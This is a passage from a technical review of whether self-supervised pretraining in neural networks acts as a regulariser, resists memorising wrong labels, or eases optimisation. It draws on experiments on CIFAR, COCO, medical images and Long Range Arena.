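A negative $I$ means that the benefits of pretraining and the other regulariser overlap, and a positive $I$ means that each helps more when the other is present. Rearranging the terms gives $(a_{PR} - a_P) - (a_R - a_0)$, so $I$ is also the change that pretraining makes to the benefit of the other regulariser.

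Erhan and colleagues tried replacing pretraining with either an L2 penalty on the weights, which is ordinary weight decay, or an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero. On MNIST, a small penalty could help, but the gain was "nowhere near as large" as that from pretraining.

This experiment doesn't include a network with both pretraining and weight decay, but the main experiments partly make up for that. In those, the researchers chose the strength of weight decay separately for networks with and without pretraining, and the pretrained networks still did better. Weight decay is a poor substitute for pretraining on these digits, but that could be because it uses no information about images.

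Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, ran a more complete test on newer convolutional networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. They pretrained these as autoencoders on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned them on between 1,000 and 50,000 labels. The other regularisers were dropout, which switches off random units during training, and augmentation with small shifts and mirror images.

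With 1,000 labels and no regularisation, the network classified 44.3% of test images correctly. Pretraining alone added 4.1 points, augmentation 2.7 and dropout 0.6. All three together added 15.9 points, more than double the 7.4-point sum of their separate gains. Pretraining combined with either augmentation or dropout also added more than the sum of the two separate gains. The other regularisers therefore made pretraining more useful rather than replacing it.

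A related comparison, in which every network trained on randomly shifted images, suggests the same. With 1,000 labels, pretraining raised accuracy from 47.0% to 55.5%, and this 8.5-point gain was about twice the gain without this augmentation. With all 50,000 labels, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.7 points without the augmentation and raised it by 0.9 points with it, but both differences are small enough to be noise.

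One possible reason is that dropout and augmentation make a small training set harder to fit, and pretrained features make up for some of that difficulty. Pretraining would then help with optimisation while the other methods limited overfitting. Alternatively, each method may prevent a different kind of overfitting, and a network may need protection from several kinds before its accuracy improves much. The training accuracy of each combination would help decide between these explanations.

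Paine and colleagues also compared their results with those of an earlier study that used tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs. With 1,000 labels, pretraining raised accuracy by 3.2 points in the earlier study and by 8.4 points in theirs. Their network used rectified units, which usually make training easier, so if pretraining mainly solved a training problem, it should have helped their network less. But the newer autoencoder may also have learned better features.

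On a second dataset, STL-10, augmentation had the opposite effect. The dataset has 100,000 unlabelled photographs, and Paine and colleagues used 1,000 labelled ones at a time. Pretraining added 3.9 points, but only 1.7 when they also randomly changed the colours of the labelled images. The benefits of the two methods overlapped, with $I$ at about −2.2 points. Perhaps both made the network less dependent on the exact colours in a small set of photographs. The result of a substitution test depends on the regulariser and dataset.

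### Label smoothing after supervised pretraining

Kobyzev, Jafari and colleagues (2022), in *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?*, report a small side experiment with well-measured noise. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-100, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels. Because this pretraining is supervised, the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-supervised pretraining.

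The other regulariser was label smoothing. Normally the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing moves a little of that probability to the other classes, which discourages the network from becoming too confident. The table shows mean test accuracy and its standard deviation over ten runs.

| Starting weights | Without smoothing (%) | With smoothing (%) | Gain (points) |
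|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.04 ± 0.26 | 78.01 ± 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet with labels | 78.17 ± 0.27 | 78.67 ± 0.20 | 0.50 |

Pretraining roughly halved the gain from label smoothing, so $I$ is −0.47 points. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.15 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of it. The 0.50-point gain that label smoothing still gives after pretraining is also several times its standard error of about 0.11. The gains from the two methods therefore partly overlap here, but each method still helps when the other is used.

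The same researchers found something similar in a small language model with self-supervised pretraining. On a task of sorting sentences into five sentiment classes, a variant of label smoothing made a statistically significant difference to a model trained from scratch ($p = 0.01$) but not to a pretrained one ($p = 0.46$). Eight runs of each are too few to rule out a small benefit to the pretrained model.

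### Strong augmentation on COCO

Augmentation has become much stronger since the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2014. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained object detectors on all 118,000 labelled COCO images with four levels of augmentation. They trained each network until further training stopped helping. The table gives average precision for EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, with random starting weights and with supervised ImageNet pretraining.

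| Augmentation | Random weights | Supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, crops and slight resizing | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| The same plus AutoAugment, a learned set of distortions | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| AutoAugment with resizing from half to double | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| RandAugment, a random set of distortions, with the same resizing | 44.3 | 43.3 |

Pretraining improved results by 0.3 points with the weakest augmentation but worsened them by 1.0 with the strongest. One would expect the benefit to shrink if augmentation did the same job as pretraining, but redundancy alone would reduce it only to zero.

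Too much regularisation doesn't explain the pretrained network's lower score well, because stronger augmentation should then have hurt it. Instead, its score rose at every step, by 3.8 points in total, while the network trained from scratch gained 5.1 points. Zoph and colleagues suggest that pretraining taught the network features that suit classification but not detection. Detection requires locating objects, which is often unnecessary for classifying a photograph.

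When labels were scarce, supervised pretraining helped even with the strongest augmentation. It raised average precision from 30.7 to 33.3 with a fifth of the COCO labels, but lowered it from 39.6 to 38.8 with half of them.

Zoph and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a self-supervised contrastive method that matches two altered copies of an image. With all the labels and the strongest augmentation, average precision was 41.1 from random weights and 40.4 after either SimCLR or supervised pretraining.

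They compared both with self-training, another way of using unlabelled images. They trained a detector on COCO and used it to predict boxes for ImageNet photographs, then trained a second detector on both the COCO labels and the predicted boxes. This raised average precision to 41.9, 0.8 points higher than training from scratch.

So the ImageNet photographs could still improve the detector, even with strong augmentation and all the COCO labels. Pretraining didn't provide that benefit, probably because its tasks matched detection poorly. Zoph and colleagues tested SimCLR only with the strongest augmentation and all the labels. Their result therefore doesn't show that augmentation had removed a benefit, because contrastive pretraining might not have helped on full COCO with weak augmentation either.

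Li, Xie and colleagues later found that pretraining a network to fill in image patches helped in much the same setting, by as much as 2.6 points. They trained their COCO detectors with even wider resizing, from a tenth of the original size to double. They also used drop path, a regulariser that randomly skips parts of the network during training, which improved detectors trained from scratch by up to 2 points. Contrastive and supervised pretraining still hurt, as Zoph and colleagues had found. Filling in a patch requires features that encode what is where in the image, which may be why those features suit detection better.

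The best strength of drop path for the base model was 0.1 from every starting point, including random weights. If pretraining had the same effect as drop path, the pretrained networks should have needed less of it. The researchers tried only four strengths (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), so they could have missed a small difference. Most pretrained networks also showed signs of overfitting when training went on long enough, typically by 100 passes over the labelled images, so pretraining did not remove the need for other regularisers.

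### A recent test on photographs and retinal scans

Li, Teh and colleagues give a more recent comparison using self-pretraining. Their method, DiffPT, trains the network to remove noise from images, at levels from slight to overwhelming. The table compares it with SimCLR and training from scratch. Scores for the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet photographs are accuracies. The score for the retinal scans is the percentage chance that the network rates a randomly chosen eye with moderate or worse diabetic eye disease above a randomly chosen eye without it.

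| Dataset | Share of images | From scratch | SimCLR | DiffPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 42.4 | 54.3 | 49.7 |
| | 10% | 76.2 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| | 100% | 93.1 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 4.8 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| | 10% | 27.0 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| | 100% | 58.4 | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| Retinal scans | 1% | 61.8 | 64.3 | 74.4 |
| | 10% | 69.1 | 82.5 | 85.4 |
| | 100% | 82.9 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

Fine-tuning used only light augmentation, consisting of small shifts and mirror images of the photographs. Pretraining helped when images were scarce, but with the full datasets DiffPT made almost no difference and SimCLR lowered accuracy by 1.9 and 3.5 points. The benefit can evidently disappear even when augmentation is light.

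The retinal scans had heavier augmentation, with flips in both directions, rotation by any angle and slight resizing. DiffPT still added 11.7 points when the network trained on all 35,126 scans, so pretraining can remain very useful alongside a fair amount of augmentation and tens of thousands of labels. Comparing the datasets doesn't show how augmentation changes the benefit, because they differ in many other ways and each had only one level of augmentation.

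The signs of this disease can be as small as a few pixels. Rotating a scan gives the network another view of them but doesn't help it pick them out from the rest of the image. A network trained from scratch might fail to find the signs, or it might memorise the training scans using irrelevant details. Low training accuracy would suggest the first problem, a failure of optimisation, while high training accuracy with poor test results would suggest overfitting.

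## Experiments with wrong labels

A network can lower its training loss by learning what distinguishes the classes or by memorising individual images, and the loss alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers can tell the two apart by deliberately mislabelling some training images. If they pick cat photographs at random and label them as trucks, nothing sets those photographs apart from the other cat photographs, so a network can fit the wrong labels only by memorising the images, which cannot help it classify new ones.

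Not fitting wrong labels also raises a network's training loss. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and a network gives each of them a probability of 0.001. Its loss on each is about 6.9, which adds about 0.14 to the average. A network that had memorised the wrong labels would have a lower training loss and probably a worse test accuracy. Real datasets usually contain some labelling mistakes, so this could account for part of Selfie's higher training loss, but Trinh and colleagues didn't test this.

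### Three gaps that limit overfitting

Bansal and colleagues use wrong labels to put a limit on the generalisation gap. They train the same system twice, once on the original labels and once after replacing each label, with probability $\eta$, by a class drawn at random. They then measure four accuracies, always against the original labels:

- $\text{Train}$ is accuracy on the training set after the clean run.
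- $\text{Train}(\eta)$ is accuracy on the whole training set after the noisy run.
- $\text{NTrain}(\eta)$ is accuracy after the noisy run on only those training images whose labels are wrong.
- $\text{Test}$ is accuracy on new images after the clean run.

The robustness gap, $\text{Train} - \text{Train}(\eta)$, is the drop in training accuracy that the wrong labels cause. The memorisation gap, $\text{Train}(\eta) - \text{NTrain}(\eta)$, is the measure of memorisation described earlier. The rationality gap, $\text{NTrain}(\eta) - \text{Test}$, is positive if the network does better on images with wrong labels than on images it never saw. The name comes from the idea that a wrong label should be no more useful than no label.

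The three differences add up to $\text{Train} - \text{Test}$, the generalisation gap, because the middle terms cancel. Bansal and colleagues count any negative difference as zero. This never lowers the sum, so the generalisation gap is never more than the sum of the three gaps.

In an invented example with a frozen representation, training accuracy is 0.92 after the clean run and 0.91 after the noisy run. Accuracy is 0.89 on the mislabelled images and 0.88 on the test set. The robustness gap is 0.01, the memorisation gap is 0.02 and the rationality gap is 0.01. Their sum, 0.04, equals the generalisation gap because none of the differences is negative.

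For comparison, a ten-class network could fit every label in its training set with $\eta = 0.05$. A random replacement matches the original class a tenth of the time, so 4.5% of the labels are wrong. After the noisy run, the network predicts the original class for 95.5% of the training images and for none of the mislabelled ones. The memorisation gap is 0.955, the robustness gap is 0.045 and the rationality gap is zero. Their sum is 1, so the bound allows any generalisation gap. The network may still classify new images well, but we can't tell from these measurements.

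### The limit on memorisation

The main theorem applies when a simple classifier learns from a frozen representation:

$$\text{memorisation gap} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled training examples and $\eta$ is the probability of replacing a label. $C$ is the complexity of the simple classifier, measured by how much information its predictions carry about the random label changes. $C$ can't exceed the information needed to describe the classifier. The formula doesn't include the encoder's complexity, so the encoder can be any size.

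The proof has three steps:

1. Pretraining doesn't use labels, so the representation contains no information about which labels the researchers changed. Only the simple classifier can contain any.
2. The changes to different labels are independent. The classifier's information about all of them therefore comes to at most $C/n$ per image on average.
3. For a random training image, consider whether its label is wrong and whether the classifier predicts its original class. If these two facts share little information, a wrong label can hardly change the chance of a correct prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the change is at most $\sqrt{C/2n}$ divided by the probability of a wrong label. This change is the memorisation gap.

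In the proof, $\eta$ is the probability that a label is wrong. The actual probability is slightly lower than $\eta$ if a random replacement can match the original class, which raises the limit by a ninth when there are ten classes.

The limit is hard to make useful. With 50,000 images and $\eta = 0.05$, it falls below 100% only if $C$ is less than 250 nats, or about 360 bits. A linear classifier with 2,048 features and ten classes has more than 20,000 weights, so describing it would take far more than that. Bansal and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the predictions depend on the label changes, using 20 noisy runs on CIFAR-10. For one SimCLR network, the resulting limit corresponds to a $C$ of only about 6.

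The table gives some of their results without data augmentation, all in percentage points. MoCo v2 is another contrastive method, AMDIM stands for Augmented Multiscale Deep InfoMax, and BigBiGAN learns features by generating images.

| Dataset and frozen encoder | Generalisation gap | Robustness gap | Rationality gap | Memorisation gap | Limit on memorisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR (ResNet-50) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
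| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 (ResNet-18) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM (own encoder) | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM (ResNet-50) | 14.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, SimCLRv2 (ResNet-50) | 10.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7.3 | Not calculated |
| ImageNet, BigBiGAN (ResNet-50) | 29.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 25.2 | Not calculated |

The sum of the measured gaps is usually close to the generalisation gap, and memorisation is usually the largest part. The theorem's limit is much looser. For two ImageNet networks with augmentation, the limit was 47 and 48 points, while the measured memorisation gaps were below 1 point.

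Augmentation also reduced memorisation. With ten altered copies of each image, the gap for the SimCLRv2 network in the table fell from 7.3 to 0.7 points. Part of this drop may come from the design of the experiment, because copies of the same image could receive different random labels, which a simple classifier would struggle to fit.

A small memorisation gap doesn't guarantee good generalisation. Bansal and colleagues describe an encoder that produces excellent features for the training images and only zeros for any other image. A simple classifier on top could have high training accuracy and little ability to memorise wrong labels, yet be useless on new images. This failure would appear as a large rationality gap, which the theorem doesn't limit.

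The theorem gives no useful limit for fully fine-tuned networks, because labels influence every weight and $C$ has to describe the whole network. For the ten-class network that fits every label, $C/n$ is about 0.28, and the formula gives a limit of about 7.5 on a gap that can't exceed 1.

The difference is also large in practice. When CIFAR-10 labels were completely random, linear classifiers on frozen SimCLR and AMDIM features fitted only 22% and 18% of them (guessing would give 10%), while an ordinary network trained from scratch fitted 100%. *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2020 study, also found no sign of memorisation on CIFAR when the classifier was trained separately on self-supervised features.

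### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

*Pre-train to Gain* tests whether pretraining also restrains a network that can change all its weights. The researchers pretrained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR training images for 100 passes with either SimCLR or Barlow Twins. They then fine-tuned every weight for 10 passes on the same images, with up to 80% of the labels changed to a wrong class. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five seeds.

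| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, scratch | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | CIFAR-100, scratch | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 41.4 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 77.5 | 74.9 | 27.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 57.2 | 51.1 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 30.9 |

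On CIFAR-10, SimCLR pretraining raises test accuracy by 5 points with correct labels and by 30 points when 80% of the labels are wrong. Resistance to memorisation would produce this pattern, but so could too little training for the network that started from scratch. The 5-point gain with correct labels suggests that 10 passes were not enough for that network, and wrong labels may slow its learning further.

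Replacing labels also leaves fewer correct ones. With 80% wrong, only 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are right, and pretraining usually helps when labels are scarce. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch on 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images reached 76.2% accuracy, while the network here reached 27.3% with twice as many correct labels. Its training was much shorter, but the 40,000 wrong labels probably account for most of the difference.

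In the same researchers' 100-pass runs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, the pretrained networks first had 25 passes of SimCLR. The loss curves showed that the networks trained from scratch overfitted faster. These networks also took longer to reach their best test accuracy, which was lower than that of the pretrained networks, and then lost much of it. Since more training on the labels didn't let them catch up, a shortage of training is a less likely explanation for the gap. But the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong labels each network had fitted by the end.

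In an earlier experiment, *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) asked whether wrong labels do most harm because the network memorises them or because too few correct labels remain for it to learn good features. Ghosh and Lan pretrained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR and fine-tuned all its weights for 120 epochs. With correct CIFAR-10 labels, the pretrained network reached 94.6% test accuracy, about the same as the 95.1% they quote for training from scratch. With 80% of the labels randomly replaced, it reached 88.8%, compared with 62.9% from scratch. With 90% replaced, it reached 82.9%, compared with 42.7%.

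So pretraining can help greatly with wrong labels even where it brings no gain with correct ones. However, Ghosh and Lan took the from-scratch results from other papers, which used a ResNet-18. They conclude that networks trained from scratch do badly mainly because they lack good features. If so, the benefit comes more from what the network learned before fine-tuning than from any constraint on fine-tuning itself.

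Further results in *Pre-train to Gain* suggest that fine-tuning can damage good features. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the researchers compared full fine-tuning of externally pretrained DINOv2 weights with a linear classifier on the frozen features. With correct labels, fine-tuning reached 96.8% accuracy and the linear classifier reached 94.4%. With 40% of the labels wrong, they reached 92.9% and 92.6%, so fine-tuning lost about twice as much accuracy as the linear classifier.

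### Singular values and wrong labels

In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) use singular values to explain the resistance to wrong labels. The frozen representation of the training set can be written as a matrix with one row for each image and one column for each feature. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns, each of which assigns a number to every image. Each pattern's singular value is its strength. A strong pattern might assign high numbers to all the aeroplanes and numbers near zero to everything else, while a weak one might vary from image to image with no relation to class.

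Xue and colleagues fit the labels by linear regression with a weight penalty of strength $\beta$. Along a pattern with singular value $s$, the regression reproduces a fraction

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\beta}$$

of whatever the labels contain. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reproduces 91% where $s^2 = 1$ but only 1% where $s^2 = 0.001$.

Contrastive pretraining provably produces one strong pattern for each sub-class, such as apples within the class of fruit, and makes the other patterns weak. The correct labels lie almost entirely along the strong patterns, while random label errors spread evenly over all possible patterns. With ten sub-classes and 50,000 images, the strong patterns contain 10/50,000 of the errors, or 0.02%. The regression therefore reproduces most of the correct labels and very few of the errors.

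In the ideal case, this amounts to a vote within each sub-class. Suppose there are ten classes and 80% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. Within a sub-class, the correct label gets 20% of the votes and each wrong one about 9%, so the correct label wins. It wins as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the errors go to the same wrong class, that limit drops to 50%.

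The proof assumes that altered copies of images from one sub-class resemble each other about equally and rarely resemble copies from another sub-class. It also assumes that pretraining finds the best possible solution to the contrastive task. Real classes overlap, and classification can fail well before 90% of the labels are wrong. In *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) studied supervised training on medical images and saw accuracy deteriorate before the share of wrong labels reached a similar theoretical threshold. They suspect that wrong labels corrupt the features themselves, which pretraining without labels would avoid.

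Full fine-tuning has no fixed matrix of features, so Xue and colleagues use the network's Jacobian, which records how much each output for each image would change if each weight changed slightly. Early in training, the network behaves much like a linear model with the Jacobian as its features. Gradient descent then fits each pattern at a speed proportional to its squared singular value, so it fits patterns with small singular values slowly, just as it slowly fit noise through a weakened feature in the two-example model.

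Contrastive pretraining greatly shrank the smaller singular values of a ResNet-32's Jacobian, calculated on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. During fine-tuning with 80% of the labels wrong, the pretrained network's loss on mislabelled images fell much more slowly than that of a network started from random weights, whose loss dropped sharply within a few passes through the data.

Pretraining hardly changed how well the strong patterns matched the correct labels, so the Jacobian can explain why the network is slow to fit wrong labels but not why it learns the right ones quickly. In the paper, the ten strongest patterns accounted for 10.1% of the squared length of the correct labels after pretraining and 10.0% from random weights. Predicting a 10% chance of every class for every image would also account for 10.0%.

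### Less memorisation or later memorisation

If training stops early, slow memorisation is hard to distinguish from limited memorisation. If pretraining only delays memorisation, a pretrained network should eventually fit as many wrong labels as one trained from scratch. If pretraining puts the network in a basin where memorising is harder, the network should still fit fewer wrong labels however long training lasts.

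Even without pretraining, networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. The 2020 paper *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* shows the same order in a linear model trained on two overlapping groups of points with 40% of the labels flipped. Pretraining could simply lengthen the time between the two stages.

Most of the evidence suggests that pretraining delays overfitting to wrong labels. Xue and colleagues report that their fine-tuned networks usually did better than frozen ones at first but eventually overfit, especially with many wrong labels. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same rise and fall in test accuracy on photographs of indoor scenes. There, a penalty on distance from the starting weights reduced the overfitting considerably, which suggests that the starting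 weights alone were not enough to prevent it.

The delay is especially clear in language models. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a model pretrained on unlabelled text, to find names of people, places and organisations. Its accuracy rose quickly, then stayed level for several passes through the data before it began to memorise the wrong labels. During the level stage, 30% wrong labels reduced its validation score by only 0.9%. The same model with random starting weights had no such stage.

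Tänzer and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet on CIFAR-10, and it started to memorise wrong labels at once. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations*, saw something similar after SimCLR pretraining. With 20% or 40% wrong labels, test accuracy fell from the start of fine-tuning, whereas it first rose and then fell when they trained from random weights.

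This result may not contradict Xue and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Xue and colleagues tracked the loss on the mislabelled images, which measures memorisation more directly than test accuracy does. A pretrained network may learn the correct labels quickly, after which its test accuracy can only fall. It could still be memorising the wrong labels more slowly than a network trained from scratch, whose early progress on the correct labels hides the effect of the errors it has already fitted. Xue and colleagues also used 80% wrong labels, so the amount of noise may explain some of the difference.

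Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the encoder worked better when many labels were wrong at random, while fine-tuning worked better when few were. This is consistent with the earlier argument that full fine-tuning can recover useful features but can also fit noise.

Even a temporary delay in memorisation is useful if something else stops memorisation before it starts. Early-learning regularisation pulls a network's predictions towards its own earlier ones. In Xue and colleagues' experiments with 80% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 69.5% accuracy from random weights, fine-tuning after SimCLR pretraining reached 72.0%, and the two together reached 77.7%. Adding pretraining also raised the accuracy of mixup, which trains on blends of images and of their labels, from 40.7% to 74.8%. With 20% wrong labels, pretraining improved early-learning regularisation and mixup by only about 1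 point each.

In *Pre-train to Gain*, pretrained networks learned the useful part of the task sooner and overfitted to the wrong labels later. The later overfitting counts against the idea that pretraining only helps optimisation, since that should make all labels easier to fit. We also wouldn't expect an ordinary regulariser such as weight decay to speed up the useful learning. Both effects would follow if pretrained features group images by class, because such features make correct labels easy to fit and random ones hard.

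This resistance may not be specific to pretraining. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) continues training already trained models on new images with random labels. Models with higher test accuracy took more steps to fit these labels. A pretrained network might resist wrong labels just because it already generalises well, whether that comes from regularisation or easier optimisation.

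To tell whether pretraining reduces memorisation or only delays it, researchers would have to continue both runs until accuracy on the wrong labels stopped changing, with the same learning rates and no early stopping. Comparing how many wrong labels each network had fitted when it had fitted, say, 90% of the correct ones would also help, by controlling for differences in overall speed.

### Errors that people make

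Random errors are easier to resist than the mistakes people make, which tend to involve similar classes or ambiguous images. A network can partly learn human mistakes as a rule instead of memorising each one. *Pre-train to Gain* includes versions of CIFAR labelled by human annotators, with about 40% of the labels wrong. SimCLR raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100, gains of about 6 and 4 points. With the same share of random errors, the gains were 10 and 9 points. Pretraining was shorter for the human labels (50 passes rather than 100), but the researchers found that most of the benefit came within the first 50.

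Ghosh and Lan also tested errors between similar classes, such as cats labelled as dogs. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels subject to such errors, the pretrained network reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with a published 80.1% for a different network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, it reached 54.3%, compared with 42.7%. Pretraining still helped, but specialised methods for noisy labels reached 90.4% and 73.7% without pretraining.

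Contrastive features may offer little protection against wrong labels when classes look alike, as they often do in medical images, because the network may already group images from different classes together. *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining* (2023) nevertheless found less memorisation after pretraining on X-ray and tissue images. The larger study by Khanal and colleagues found that contrastive methods were the most effective of the eight it tested on five medical datasets. Both studies used artificial label errors.

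Artificial errors may also make the delay look longer than it would be in practice. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated label errors in finding names in text. Models memorised the simulated errors late, as BERT had done, but immediately began to memorise errors from human annotators and automatic labelling.

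## Evidence that pretraining helps optimisation

The best evidence that pretraining helps optimisation comes from networks that fit their training data poorly when trained from random weights but much better after pretraining. Most of these networks are autoencoders or long-sequence transformers, whereas the network in Selfie is a convolutional image classifier.

Erhan and colleagues describe why a deep network might be hard to train from random weights. Its lower layers have to learn features that suit the upper layers while the upper layers are still learning to use them. The upper layers' task is easy once the lower layers have settled, so pretraining could help by giving the lower layers useful features before training on labels begins.

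### Coordinated weights or just a better range

Erhan and colleagues tested the conditioning account by initialising networks with weights drawn independently from histograms of the pretrained weights. The table shows test error on MNIST, with standard deviations across random seeds.

| Hidden layers | Usual random weights (%) | Weights drawn from histograms (%) | Real pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
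| One | 1.81 ± 0.07 | 1.94 ± 0.09 | 1.41 ± 0.07 |
| Two | 1.77 ± 0.10 | 1.69 ± 0.11 | 1.37 ± 0.09 |

With two hidden layers, the redrawn weights gave an improvement of 0.08 points, compared with 0.40 from real pretraining, and the researchers don't consider the 0.08-point gain significant. Pretraining produces more very large weights than a typical random start. The researchers suggest that placing such weights at random might do harm, which could explain the worse result with one layer.

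Most of the benefit disappears once the weights lose their coordination, which is strong evidence against the conditioning account for these networks. But the test doesn't distinguish between the other two accounts, since coordinated weights could either make the labels easier to fit or lead to a solution that generalises better.

### Autoencoders with a narrow middle layer

In early work on deep autoencoders, pretraining clearly improved the fit to the training data. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, trained deep networks to compress each input through a small central layer and reconstruct it. They found that gradient descent works well on these networks only if the initial weights are already close to a good solution, and they used pretraining to find such weights.

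Erhan and colleagues note that pretraining greatly reduced the training error of these autoencoders as well as their test error, which they call a strong sign of an optimisation effect. They suspect that the narrow central layer explains why their own classifiers behaved differently. Everything needed to reconstruct the input has to pass through that layer, so the upper layers can't make up for poor lower ones as they can in a wide classifier.

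But a narrow layer alone doesn't seem to be enough for pretraining to lower training loss. When the same researchers limited the top layer of a digit classifier to 20 units, the pretrained networks still finished with a higher training loss. The task may matter more than the layer's width, since reconstructing an image takes far more information than identifying the digit in it.

### Transformers on long sequences

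The strongest recent evidence comes from self-pretraining, which adds no new data. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) studied it on Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with long inputs. In one task, the network classifies greyscale CIFAR-10 images, given row by row as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. In Pathfinder, it must decide whether a line connects two points in a drawing, also given as a sequence of pixels. In ListOps, it must compute the result of nested operations on lists of numbers.

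Transformers trained from scratch had done badly on these tasks. Amos and colleagues pretrained models of the same size to fill in hidden parts of the training sequences. Average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.3%, and accuracy on the pixel sequences rose from 42.4% to 74.2%. ListOps improved from 36.4% to 59.8%, even though its numbers are random and the network can rarely work out a hidden one from the rest. The benefit there must come from something other than learning to predict the missing content.

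S4, a model designed for long sequences, gained much less from self-pretraining than a transformer did. S4 carries a running summary along the sequence, and its designers chose its starting weights so that information would fade slowly. Its average accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 86.8%, while a larger transformer's rose from 74.3% to 86.2%. We would expect this if self-pretraining mainly solves a training problem that S4's design already avoids. But on a harder version of Pathfinder with 65,536 pixels, S4 also improved substantially, from 67.8% to 87.1%.

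Two other results fit the optimisation account less well. The benefit of pretraining grew when training data were scarcer, as it would if pretraining acted as a regulariser. The larger transformer, which also encoded position differently, reached 75.0% on the pixel sequences from scratch and 86.0% after self-pretraining, so the very poor results from random weights depended partly on the choice of model.

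### Training accuracy and validation accuracy

Coser and colleagues reproduced most of these results and also measured training accuracy. They trained on the labels for 100 passes, either from scratch or after 200 passes of self-pretraining. The table also includes a dataset swap, in which they pretrained the CIFAR-10 model on Pathfinder drawings and the Pathfinder model on CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives training accuracy followed by the best validation accuracy, in percent.

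| Task and number of layers | From scratch | Self-pretrained | Pretrained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 69 / 48 | 93 / 60 | 84 / 56 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 78 / 48 | 95 / 67 | 94 / 56 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 88 / 50 | 96 / 72 | 97 / 57 |
| Pathfinder, 1 | 67 / 67 | 77 / 70 | 85 / 68 |
| Pathfinder, 2 | 76 / 67 | 85 / 78 | 89 / 68 |
| Pathfinder, 4 | 83 / 67 | 97 / 85 | 91 / 68 |

Self-pretraining raised training accuracy in every row, the opposite of what we would expect from the higher training loss in Selfie. In the one-layer CIFAR-10 model, pretraining improved the fit but widened the generalisation gap from 21 points to 33, because training accuracy rose by 24 points and validation accuracy by only 12.

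In the three-layer CIFAR-10 model, training accuracy rose by only 8 points, while the gap between training and validation accuracy shrank from 38 points to 24. Validation accuracy therefore rose by 22 points, 8 from a better fit and 14 from a smaller gap. In the four-layer Pathfinder model, a better fit contributed 14 of the 18 points gained, so both accounts seem to apply to the deeper models.

Some of the optimisation problem may not show up in training accuracy. When the CIFAR-10 model was trained from scratch, adding layers raised training accuracy from 69% to 88% but left validation accuracy almost unchanged. The larger models might have memorised images because gradient descent couldn't find a useful way of combining the pixels. That would look like overfitting, but the cause would be a failure to train one part of the network.

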